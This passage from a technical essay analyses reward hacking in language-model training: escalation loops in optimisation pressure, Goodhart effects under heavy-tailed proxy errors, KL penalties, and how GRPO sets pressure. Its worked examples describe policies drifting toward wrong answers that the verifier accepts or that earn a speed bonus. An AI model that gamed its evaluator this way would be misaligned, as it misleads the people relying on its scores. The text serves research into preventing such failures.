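If the score is bounded, its variance eventually falls as pressure rises, because more outputs sit at or near the top score and there is less variation left to select on. In the pass/fail example, the variance is 0.249 at the tipping point but only 0.041 at the upper fixed point. With Gaussian scores the variance never falls, and with exponential scores it increases.

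Suppose pressure follows the linear rule and scores lie in a range of width w. The variance of the scores can't exceed w²/4, so the loop has one stable fixed point whenever k is below 4/w². For any k, the pressure can't exceed λ₀ plus k times the top score.

One way to stabilise the loop is to clip the reward, which means capping scores at a set value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends clipping or normalising rewards to prevent unbounded returns. In the Gaussian example with k = 1.5, clipping the scores at three standard deviations stops the runaway, and the pressure settles at about 5.2. But the pressure can still settle at a very high level. The upper fixed point of the pass/fail loop has a λ of 7.7, which multiplies the odds of every passing output, including incorrect ones, by about 2,200. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) says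 of reward hacking in general that reshaping the reward can't withstand excessively aggressive optimisation, and that designers also need to limit how far the policy drifts.

The protection also depends on the pressure rule. Suppose λ increases with the log odds of passing instead of the pass rate:

Λ(p) = λ₀ + c · ln(p/(1 − p))

The slope of this rule is c/(p(1 − p)), which cancels the variance p(1 − p), so the gain is c at every pass rate. If c is above 1, the pressure can grow without limit even though the pass rate never exceeds 100%. A ceiling on the score limits the loop only if the rule sets a finite pressure at that ceiling. A designer might create a rule without such a limit by accident, for example by raising the pressure by a fixed amount each time the failure rate halves.

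### Relaxing the assumptions

The loop model assumes that every round finds the ideal tilted policy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) lists three reasons why training misses its ideal solution: the trained model may be unable to represent it, the data are only a sample, and the optimiser stops early. If stopping early is the only problem, and each round covers a fixed fraction of the distance to the new λ, only the loop's speed changes. The fixed points stay where they are, and a gain above 1 is still unstable.

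The speed will vary with the pass rate, though. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that low reward variance makes the gradient vanish, even with a KL penalty. At a pass rate of 1%, the variance is about 0.01, a twenty-fifth of its value at 50%. A real run may therefore stay at a low pass rate that the exact model would leave in one round. Training can also produce a policy that isn't a tilt of the reference, for instance because learning to pass one kind of test changes the model's behaviour elsewhere. In that case, λ doesn't fully describe the policy.

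Mroueh shows that if the exact loop converges, inexact training ends with a pass rate within 2δ* of the fixed point, where δ* is the total error added over all rounds. The bound requires δ* to be less than 1, including any magnification of earlier errors. This condition is hard to meet near a tipping point, where each round enlarges the error from the previous one.

Resetting the reference policy is a bigger change. If each round tilts the latest policy, as in the iterative version of GRPO, the total pressure L follows

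Lₜ₊₁ = Lₜ + Λ(S(Lₜ))

Each round now multiplies a small deviation by 1 + g, so any positive gain makes deviations grow. In the pass/fail example, the pass rate no longer gets stuck at the low fixed point. With the same 1% start, λ₀ = 1 and k = 7, it rises to 2.9%, 8.9%, 33% and 93% over four rounds. It would also rise towards 100% under constant pressure, so the feedback only speeds up the rise, and there is no tipping point between success and failure.

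Using a single number for the pressure is another simplification. A language model answers many prompts, and the tilt shifts probability among the answers to each prompt separately, so the variance in the loop gain is the average variance within a prompt. If a language model always passes half of its prompts and always fails the other half, its pass rate is 50% and its overall score variance is 0.25, but the gain is zero because no prompt has both passing and failing answers to shift probability between. Calculating the gain from the overall pass rate would badly overstate it.

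Different tasks can also have different pressures that affect each other. Volpe uses a matrix of feedback strengths for the corresponding problem of several types of people who influence one another. An equilibrium is stable if the *spectral radius* of the matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. Suppose two tasks each have a gain of 0.6, so each would settle on its own. If extra pressure on either task also adds 0.6 times as much to the other's next pressure, raising both pressures by one unit raises each by 1.2 at the next step, and the pair is unstable. If the tasks compete, so that extra pressure on one subtracts 0.6 times as much from the other's next pressure, the pair is also unstable, but the pressure on one task rises while the pressure on the other falls.

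The proxy may also change. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) distinguishes a policy that adapts to an unchanging evaluator from a cycle in which designers repair the evaluator and the policy then exploits the repaired version. The model in this section covers only an unchanging evaluator. A repair would change the reward function, the reference pass rate and possibly every fixed point. In the pass/fail example, harder tests that cut the reference pass rate from 1% to 0.5% would eliminate the upper fixed point, and a policy at 95.7% would drift down and eventually collapse to 1.5%. Maier and colleagues describe a further possibility, in which an AI model's influence on its environment changes the objective during training. They leave it out of their formal argument because they consider the research too preliminary.

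A training program estimates the score from a limited number of outputs. At the tipping point of 53%, a pass rate measured from 64 outputs has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and an error of that size shifts the next λ by 0.44. The two runs above that started at 50% and 56% would therefore be hard to tell apart. Chance could decide which stable fixed point a run reaches, so two runs with identical settings could end at 3.4% and 95.7%.

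Noise also makes real curves harder to interpret. Mroueh trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on grade-school mathematics problems and tracked its success rate on a few randomly selected test questions. Some rates quickly rose to 100%, while others oscillated roughly as the theory allows. But each estimate used only 50 answers, so its standard error could be as large as 7 percentage points, and small swings could be sampling error rather than feedback.

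Limited sampling can also stop a runaway. By the fifth round of the Gaussian example, the average score is 13 standard deviations above the reference mean, and fewer than one in 10³⁹ of the reference policy's outputs score that high. A program that reweights a million outputs from the reference policy can't raise the average above the highest score among them, usually about five standard deviations above the mean. On-policy training can go further because each new sample comes from a policy that has already shifted towards higher scores.

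## When growing pressure harms the true objective

The loop gain determines whether pressure keeps growing, but it depends only on the proxy score, so it can't be used to tell whether the growth does harm. That depends on the true value of the high-scoring outputs. Let V be the true value of an output and r its score. Exact tilting raises the average score at the rate Var(r) and changes the average true value at the rate Cov(V, r). The covariance can start positive and turn negative. The average true value then rises and later falls, while the average score keeps climbing because a variance can't be negative.

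### Accepted errors that score higher

Suppose that 9% of the reference policy's outputs are correct, 1% are errors that the verifier accepts, and the verifier rejects the other 90%. If every accepted output scores 1, exact tilting keeps errors at 10% of accepted outputs, so the policy approaches 90% correct outputs and 10% errors as the pressure grows.

Now suppose the reward includes a small bonus for fast code, and incorrect repairs that pass the tests happen to run faster than correct ones. Correct repairs score 1, and incorrect repairs that pass score 1.2.

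| Pressure λ | Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 40% | 7% | 54% | 0.48 |
| 5.1 | 73% | 22% | 4% | 1.00 |
| 11 | 50% | 50% | under 0.1% | 1.10 |
| 20 | 14% | 86% | under 0.1% | 1.17 |

Correct outputs become more common only while they score above the average. They score 1, so their share peaks when the average reaches 1, at λ = ln(450)/1.2, about 5.09. Errors overtake them at λ = ln(9)/0.2, about 11. A smaller bonus for errors delays this decline. If errors scored 1.02, the share of correct outputs would peak at 88% near λ = 8.2, and errors would not overtake them until λ reached about 110.

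Under the pressure rule from the earlier pass/fail example, Λ(S) = 1 + 7S, pressure rises in both cases. With equal scores, the loop settles at λ ≈ 8.0 with almost 90% of outputs correct. With the bonus, it settles at λ ≈ 8.5 with 62% correct and 38% accepted errors. The loop gain at this second settling point is only about 0.08, so the loop is very stable and holds the policy well past the peak. A constant λ of 11, without any feedback, would do more damage.

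The loop can also skip over the peak in correct outputs. Starting from the reference policy, the share of correct outputs over five rounds is 34%, 69%, 68%, 63% and 62%. Between the second and third rounds, λ jumps from 3.8 to 7.2. Someone who checked every output by hand after each round would see an apparent plateau at 69% and miss the 73% that a λ of 5.1 gives.

### When the score is the goal plus an error

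For scores that aren't pass/fail, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the goal and ξ is the error. It studies how G changes when only the top fraction of candidates by M is kept and the cut-off becomes stricter. In most of its results the error is independent of the goal, and the effect on G depends on the error's *tail*, meaning how quickly larger errors become less likely. Their probability falls at least exponentially in a light tail, and more slowly than any exponential in a heavy tail, such as a power law.

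*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains how the effect of strict selection depends on the tails of the goal and error distributions. Under a normal distribution, a value at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being 5 or more above it. Because extreme values become improbable so quickly, a high total of goal and error usually combines a fairly high goal with a fairly high error. With heavy tails, a high total usually comes almost entirely from one of the two. If the error has the heavier tail, strict selection mostly finds large errors, and the goal value is about what a random draw would give.

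In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption and study two kinds of dependence. The table combines results from both papers.

| Goal | Error | Average goal under stricter selection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal and less variable, independent or not | Rises without limit | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential, independent | Rises, then stays level | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
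| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law, independent | Rises, then falls back to the unselected average | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |
| Exponential | Power law, larger when the goal is low | Falls to zero | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
| Negative, with no lower limit | Power law, with heavier tails at worse goals | Falls without limit | El-Mhamdi and Hoang |

The fall in the uniform case occurs because the higher the threshold a power-law error must exceed, the more it exceeds that threshold on average. With a decay power of 3.5, errors above 5 average 8.3 and errors above 6 average 10. If the cut-off for M is 6, outputs with a goal of 1 need an error of at least 5, and those that pass have an average M of 9.3. Outputs with a goal of 0 need an error of at least 6, and those that pass have an average M of 10. Among outputs that pass, worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores. For this kind of error, El-Mhamdi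 and Hoang suggest that even a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal justifies selecting no more narrowly than about the top 14%.

In the normal case, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the average goal above a high cut-off m is approximately

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c) · m

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. The sum a + c is also the covariance between goal and measure. So a proxy in this model can be bad from the outset, but it can't start out good and turn bad. The Gaussian runaway in the previous section could therefore be harmless. If the score were the sum of an independent goal with variance 0.8 and an error with variance 0.2, every unit of λ would add 0.8 to the average goal, however far the pressure ran.

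Lighter error tails aren't always safer. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's exponential case, the average goal falls roughly as (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error, m is the cut-off, and b is now the decay power of the error. At a cut-off of 10η, the average goal is about 0.01 with a power of 3, but about 0.001 with a power of 4, which gives a lighter tail. Large errors occur mainly where the goal is low, and with a lighter tail they occur where it is even lower.

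Selection can stop improving the goal even when the error averages zero at every level of the goal. In an example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the goal has a standard normal distribution, and the error has a variance of 4 when the goal is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. Very strict selection then finds mediocre outputs with large errors, and the average goal stops improving. The paper states that this average tends to 0, but direct calculation gives 1, because outputs near the top of the mediocre range need the smallest error to pass.

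Most of these results assume a hard cut-off, and exact tilting is less harmful. If the goal G and the error ξ are independent under the reference policy, they remain independent after a tilt, because exp(λ(G + ξ)) splits into one factor for the goal and one for the error. The covariance between goal and score then equals the variance of the goal, so exact tilting can't lower the true objective at any pressure for which the tilted policy exists. This result is derived here, not taken from a published finding. A hard cut-off makes goal and error dependent among the outputs that pass, since an output with a low goal needs a large error to get through. The speed bonus example doesn't rely on tails, because ξ already depends on the goal, being 1.2 for accepted errors and 0 for everything else.

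### Why a KL penalty may not help

With heavy-tailed scores, the tilted policy doesn't exist, and a KL penalty may do little. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that some policies can then reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy, whether or not error and goal are independent. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ under the reference policy. A score above one million then has probability 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this to 1 in 10,000 gets an average score of at least 100, yet its KL divergence from the reference is only about 0.003 nats. If the true value is light-tailed, such a small divergence barely changes its average.

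This proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. With an ordinary penalty, *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers it more likely that the score and KL divergence both keep growing, in which case the true objective can grow too. It is more pessimistic about training programs that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the score is very high, such a program can raise it further by making the exploits more extreme and lowering quality elsewhere to allow for them.

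The paper tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. Their scores on sampled text looked mostly light-tailed. A search for sequences that the larger model would overrate found one that scored about 1.9 above normal, but using it 1% of the time would raise the average score by only 0.02 and require 13 nats of KL divergence. A stronger search might find sequences that the model overrates more, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are also light-tailed.

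El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that feedback between a system and its users may produce heavier tails. They simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it has shown, and a measure that underestimated how fast this happens. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among all the settings was 56,539. They call this result suggestive but not compelling. The simulation also selected a setting only once, so it isn't an escalation loop.

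### Measured rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in GPT-3-era language models. A reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of human judgement and supplied the "gold" score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold score. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, they fitted

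best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the change in the gold score and α and β are constants that differ between the two methods. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), and all the improvement is gone at four times the KL of the peak. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and loses all its improvement at about 7.4 times the KL. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

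Larger proxy models and more data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at nearly the same KL distance. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At a given KL distance, the penalty raised the proxy score without measurably improving the gold score, though the team warned that this could depend on the training settings.

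If independent Gaussian noise had been the only problem, the gold score would have risen steadily with the proxy, so something else must explain the observed declines. *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes them to dependence between error and true value, because the reward models it tested appeared light-tailed. Optimising for errors may favour features that people actively dislike.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that learn from preference comparisons without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted GPT-4's judgements of the answers with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse. These results use GPT-4 as a stand-in for human judgement.

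### Running into a boundary

Karwowski and colleagues explain the rise and fall without appealing to noise. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point in a *polytope*, a many-dimensional shape with flat sides. Total reward is a linear function of the point's position, so each reward function has a direction in which total reward rises fastest. The angle between two such directions measures how much the reward functions differ.

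In a two-dimensional example, the true reward rises towards the east and the proxy rises towards the north-east. Training moves the policy north-east, raising both rewards, until the policy hits a wall that runs north-north-west. Sliding along the wall still raises the proxy, because moving north raises it more than moving west lowers it. But moving west also lowers the true reward. With more pressure, the policy may hit more walls, and each change of direction can cause the true reward to start falling.

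The team tested this in grid worlds, a cliff-walking task, and random and tree-shaped environments. They mixed each true reward with a second, random one to make ten proxies, ranging from nearly identical to the true reward to nearly unrelated to it, and optimised each proxy at many levels of pressure. In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. That figure includes drops of any size and depends on the set of proxies, so it isn't an estimate for reinforcement learning in general.

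If a designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, a safe rule is to stop training when the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the steepest possible rate. In the two-dimensional picture θ is 45°, so the threshold is 71% of the steepest rate. Sliding along the wall achieves only 38%, so training stops there. The rule prevented every decline in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This caution is necessary because a true reward pointing north would also be 45° from the proxy, and for that reward the policy should have continued.

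Even a small error in the reward can cause a large failure. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an environment where reaching the final goal gives a large reward, M, but commits the agent to a very long stay in an ordinary state. If the proxy also gives a small reward for an intermediate state on the way to the goal, the agent can average M/20 by staying there. This is more than it would average by going to the goal, so the best policy under the proxy never reaches the goal.

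### Trading away what the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that omit some of the things people care about. In its model, people want more of each of the world's several attributes, but every increase uses limited resources. If a robot optimising such a proxy converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, as long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy counts.

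Their example is a content recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each and the others at 6 each, so utility starts at 16, and nothing can go below zero. The recommender first raises revenue and engagement within the limit, then trades away diversity and well-being to raise them further. If it raises the first two equally and cuts the other two equally, utility rises to 20 when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to 14.1 as diversity and well-being reach zero.

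A further theorem gives two conditions under which utility falls below any chosen level. The first, *compactness*, requires that for every level of utility, the states that reach it within the available resources form a closed and bounded set, even ignoring the attributes' lower limits. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that attributes may not be able to fall that far. In his example, two features, x and y, can't go below zero and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y and the proxy is x. Maximising the proxy leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Starting from (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25, but starting from (2, 2), it rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. It also excludes any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can fail there too.

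Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance*, which holds when some feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. If it holds, fully optimising the proxy must leave things worse than today. The condition holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2). It comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it gives a designer something specific to check.

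A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* raised a different objection, that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model rules out improvements that require no trade-off, such as a more efficient design. This is slightly overstated, since the robot can raise one attribute without lowering another while resources are left over. But the resource limit is fixed, so the model does exclude inventions that would let people have more of everything.

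These theorems describe where full optimisation ends but not how fast it gets there, so an escalation loop that settles early may never reach the decline. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the proxy as conditions change can avoid the decline. Neth replies that their method requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and people use proxies because they lack such measurements. He suggests stopping when things start to get worse, which requires knowing only the direction of change. In an escalation loop this warning may come late, as in the speed-bonus example, where one round nearly doubled the pressure and skipped the peak.

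Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and that strong optimisation plausibly causes serious harm by default. The claim about default harm goes further than the evidence above, where the outcome varies with the tails, the dependence between error and goal, and the environment. The claim about the breaking point is better supported, because Gao and colleagues could predict the decline by querying the gold model at will, which designers usually cannot do.

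Maier and colleagues therefore want a limit on optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the papers by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell and by Karwowski and colleagues among works that discuss limiting optimisation power. Because successive tilts add up, such a limit has to apply to their total. With the speed bonus, for example, three tilts at λ = 2 add up to 6, which is past the peak at 5.1.

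## Training algorithms whose pressure depends on the score

To limit the total pressure, a designer must know how much the training algorithm applies. In GRPO, the pressure depends on the pass rate as well as on the designer's choice of β, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Mroueh derives the exact relationship under idealised conditions. Other training methods also change the pressure as they run, but not always in response to the score.

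### How GRPO sets the pressure

Suppose a model passes a prompt's tests with probability p. The rewards then have mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). In a very large group, a passing output has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and a failing one has −p/√(p(1 − p)), so the gap between them is 1/√(p(1 − p)). In the earlier group of ten with two passes, the standard deviation was 0.4, so the gap between the advantages of +2 and −0.5 was 1/0.4 = 2.5.

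Only the gap affects the tilt, because adding the same number to every reward leaves the tilted policy unchanged. If each round maximises the average advantage minus β times the KL divergence from a fixed reference policy, the resulting pressure is

Λ(p) = 1 / (β √(p(1 − p) + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With β = 1, the pressure is 2 at a pass rate of 50%, 3.3 at 90% and about 10 at 99%. It is also 3.3 at 10% and about 10 at 1%, because the formula treats passes and failures symmetrically.

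When the pass rate is above 50%, raising it increases the pressure, as an escalation loop requires. Below 50%, the feedback is negative because a higher pass rate reduces the pressure. The pass rate can't exceed 100%, but this does little to limit the pressure, which at that rate is 316 with β = 1 and ε = 0.00001 and would be infinite without ε.

Applying this pressure to a reference policy with pass rate p₀ gives Mroueh's recursion:

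pₜ₊₁ = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p₀)/p₀) · exp(−Λ(pₜ)))

Mroueh proves that every fixed point of this recursion is higher than the reference pass rate if the reference policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails. This is because Λ is always positive, so each round multiplies the reference policy's odds of passing by a number greater than 1. The same argument shows that the pass rate is above the reference policy's in every round after the start, but it doesn't show that the pass rate rises from each round to the next.

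Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that the theorem holds for any pass/fail reward, so GRPO also amplifies wrong answers that pass the tests. Exact tilting does not change the share of wrong answers among those that pass. Similarly, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) find in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* that correct solutions keep their relative proportions in a gradient-flow model of GRPO.

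### Three runs of the recursion

The table gives pass rates calculated from the recursion with ε = 0.00001. Each run starts from its reference policy.

| Round | β = 1, reference 10% | β = 0.5, reference 10% | β = 5, reference 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 75.7% | 98.9% | 35.2% |
| 2 | 53.3% | over 99.99% | 0.15% |
| 3 | 45.2% | 100% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 45.3% | 100% | 0.18% |
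| 5 | 45.3% | 100% | 10.3% |

In the first run, the low initial pass rate produces a pressure of 3.3, which raises the pass rate to 75.7%. At that pass rate the pressure is only 2.3, so the pass rate falls in the next round, even though nothing has gone wrong with the training. The run settles at about 45.3%. A constant pressure of 2 would give 45.1%, so the feedback has almost no effect on the final pass rate in this run.

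The same settings also have a tipping point near 96.7% and another stable fixed point at practically 100%. If an experimenter swapped in a model that passes 97% of the time, its pass rate would rise to 97.5%, 98.5%, 99.8% and 100% over the next rounds. If the model passed 96% of the time, its pass rate would fall to 94.8%, 91.0% and 78.4%, and eventually to 45.3%. In this upper range, the recursion behaves like the pass/fail loop with a linear rule.

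Halving β to 0.5 removes the tipping point and the fixed point near 45%. The only remaining fixed point is at practically 100%, and the run nearly reaches it in one round. The lower stable fixed point disappears once β falls below about 0.70, but the run already goes to 100% below about 0.76, because the first round jumps past the tipping point. A designer who calculated only the fixed points would therefore miss the runaway between 0.70 and 0.76.

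The third run has a fixed point at about 0.86% but never settles there. A very low pass rate produces strong pressure, which raises the pass rate until the pressure is too weak to maintain it. This negative feedback overshoots, so the pass rate swings up and down instead of escalating. Mroueh calls this behaviour divergent, but further iteration shows that the swings narrow until the pass rate alternates between about 0.23% and 5.9%.

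The loop gain explains the difference. At a fixed point p*, the condition that the gain lie between −1 and 1 becomes Mroueh's lower bound on β:

β > p*(1 − p*) · |2p* − 1| / (2 (p*(1 − p*) + ε)^(3/2))

The gain is −0.09 at the first run's fixed point, so the run settles quickly. The gain at its tipping point is about 2.6. The third run has a gain of −1.06, just outside the stable range.

The bound can mislead a designer who uses it to choose β, because changing β also moves the fixed point. For the third run, the bound requires β to be above about 5.3. But at β = 5.5 the fixed point falls to about 0.78%, where the bound is about 5.6, so the run is still unstable. Accounting for the moving fixed point raises the threshold to about 5.7.

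### What the exact model leaves out

The recursion assumes exact optimisation in every round and omits clipping. Mroueh describes extending the results to clipped training as technically difficult. A typical clip removes the incentive to make a passing output more than 20% likelier or a failing output more than 20% less likely. If the clip applies to whole outputs, training gives a model that passes 10% of the time no incentive to exceed 28% in one round, so the jump to 75.7% couldn't happen.

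Clipping doesn't move the fixed points, because the old and new policies are identical there, which leaves nothing to clip. But clipping can change which fixed point a run reaches, since smaller steps may not jump past a tipping point.

Group size matters more, because the formula for Λ uses the exact pass rate, while GRPO estimates it from a finite group. If some outputs in a group of 16 pass and others fail, the standard deviation of their rewards is at least 0.24, and if all 16 agree, the group has no effect. Averaged over all the groups a policy might produce, the effective pressure stays below √(G − 1)/β, where G is the group size. This limit follows from the GRPO formula but is not one of Mroueh's results.

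With groups of 16 and β = 1, the effective pressure is about 1.9 at a pass rate of 50%, 2.8 at 90% and 3.7 at 99%. It rises with the score above 50% but never exceeds 3.9. Starting from a reference pass rate of 10%, a pressure of 3.9 can't raise the pass rate above about 84%. Groups this small can therefore prevent the runaway that the large-group formula predicts. The tipping point at 96.7% and the fixed point at 100% disappear, leaving only one fixed point, near 44%.

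The loop also depends on where the program subtracts the KL penalty. Mroueh's version subtracts it after dividing the reward by its standard deviation, which strengthens the reward relative to the penalty. Some programs subtract the penalty before normalising. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that this multiplies the penalty by 1/√(p(1 − p)) as well, and treats it as an error because the strength of the penalty then varies across prompts and over training. But if the reward and penalty both grow by the same factor, their balance stays the same and the exact solution has a constant pressure of 1/β, so this version would not have the escalation loop that Mroueh's formula describes.

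Real training also tends to use much smaller values of β than those in the table. *DeepSeekMath* uses 0.04, which gives a pressure of at least 50 at every pass rate. One exact round would then raise the pass rate on a prompt from one in a billion under the reference policy to practically 100%, but an actual training run would almost certainly never sample a success on that prompt. At such settings the recursion predicts saturation nearly everywhere, and how quickly a run approaches it depends on factors the recursion leaves out.

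Mroueh's experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, has the same difficulty. It used β = 0.1 and groups of 16. After one pass through the training questions, the average success rate on 1,319 test questions had risen from 21% to 37.5%. Mroueh calculated a predicted fixed point for each test question and found that the success rates moved closer to these predictions but did not fully reach them. Mroueh attributes the remaining gap to computational and statistical errors.

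At β = 0.1 the pressure is at least 20, which multiplies the odds of success by nearly 500 million. The exact theory therefore predicts a success rate of practically 100% on any question that the reference model answered correctly even once in 50 attempts. It predicts no change on questions with a success rate of zero. Some of the questions may have stayed near zero because the model sampled its answers at a low temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated answers very similar.

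The rise to 37.5% is consistent with the theorem but weak evidence for the feedback. Almost any successful training would raise the average, and the experiment had no comparison run without the division. The recursion also applies to training prompts, while the success rates came from test questions. A more direct test would train two copies of a model with the same β, one with the division and one without, and compare the success rates at which individual prompts settle.

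*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) also compared theory with training, but for a reward that includes a bonus for diversity within the group. In one setting, the calculated probability of the best answer is 87.5% without the division and 68.6% with it. Qwen3.5-9B, trained with the division, reached 69.5%. So the division can change where a trained model settles by a predictable amount. But because this reward depends on the other outputs in the group, the result doesn't confirm Mroueh's recursion for ordinary pass/fail tests.

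### Removing the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes dropping the standard deviation from GRPO's advantage formula, because dividing by it gives prompts with very high or very low pass rates more weight than prompts of medium difficulty. Its algorithm, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), uses the reward minus the group mean as the advantage. It also drops GRPO's division by response length, which causes a separate bias.

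In Mroueh's model, the feedback loop disappears if the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation. A passing output then has an advantage of 1 − p and a failing one has −p, where p is the pass rate. The gap is always 1, so exact optimisation with a KL penalty would apply a constant pressure of 1/β. With β = 1 and a reference pass rate of 10%, the pass rate would rise to 23% in one round and stay there.

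But Dr. GRPO as published has no KL penalty. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) lists the penalty as the third thing Dr. GRPO removes. With β = 0, the exact pressure is infinite with or without the division, so the division can affect only how training reaches a policy that always passes.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what happens in a single update. Let σ be the standard deviation of a group's pass/fail rewards, and let Δs be the difference between the average direction that makes its passing outputs likelier and the average direction that makes its failing outputs likelier. The first update on a prompt is then

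with the division: σ · Δs

without the division: σ² · Δs

This is exact for a group of any size. For large groups, σ is √(p(1 − p)), so we can compare the update with the pressure that exact optimisation would apply.

| Pass rate | Exact pressure with division, β = 1 | Exact pressure without | Update multiplier with division, σ | Update multiplier without, σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
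| 90% | 3.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Under GRPO, raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% triples the exact pressure but cuts the update to about a third. Both happen because the exact pressure describes where the round would end given unlimited time, while the update multiplier measures the first step towards that point. At a high pass rate, the end point is far away in log odds, but progress towards it is slow because there are few failed outputs to compare with the passing ones.

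The intervention test therefore gives opposite results for the two measures. GRPO has a feedback loop only above a pass rate of 50% when measured by exact pressure, and only below 50% when measured by update size, because there a higher pass rate makes rewards vary more within groups and so produces a larger step. Dr. GRPO has no loop by exact pressure, but its loop by update size is stronger than GRPO's, since σ² grows proportionally faster than σ as the pass rate rises towards 50%.

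A real run takes a limited number of steps per round, so update size is probably the better guide to how the run behaves. It is still an imperfect guide, because the length of Δs can change as the model changes. The common optimiser Adam also rescales updates by their recent size, so if the gradients for all prompts shrink together, the actual steps may not shrink much.

Dividing by σ also changes what training maximises. Bay and Yearick, crediting earlier work, explain that for large groups GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p. Raising one prompt's pass rate from 0% to 10% then counts about 3.2 times as much as raising another's from 45% to 55%. A rise from 90% to 100% counts as much as one from 0% to 10%. Without the division, all three improvements count equally.

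Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on a realistic mix of problems using Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B. If groups are large, prompts with a success rate below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, their share rose less, from 14.3% to 17.0%.

The same simulation followed 6,000 artificial prompts for 150 steps, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. Among the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start, average success reached 99% with the division and 88% without it. So the extra weight on difficult prompts, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls a bias, can also help a learner with problems it rarely solves. However, the simulation represents each prompt's policy with a single number, and learning one prompt doesn't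 affect any other. Bay and Yearick describe a full language-model run as the natural next test.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* trained language models, including Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics. Its main finding was that Dr. GRPO kept incorrect answers much shorter while preserving reasoning performance. Dr. GRPO removes both the division by response length and the division by the standard deviation of rewards, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the standard deviation.

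Even without division by the standard deviation, the estimated advantages are biased if the training program discards groups in which every output gets the same reward. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that in the remaining groups, correct answers get too little credit on difficult prompts and too much on sufficiently easy ones. The division rescales this error without removing it.

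### Thresholds that move with the score

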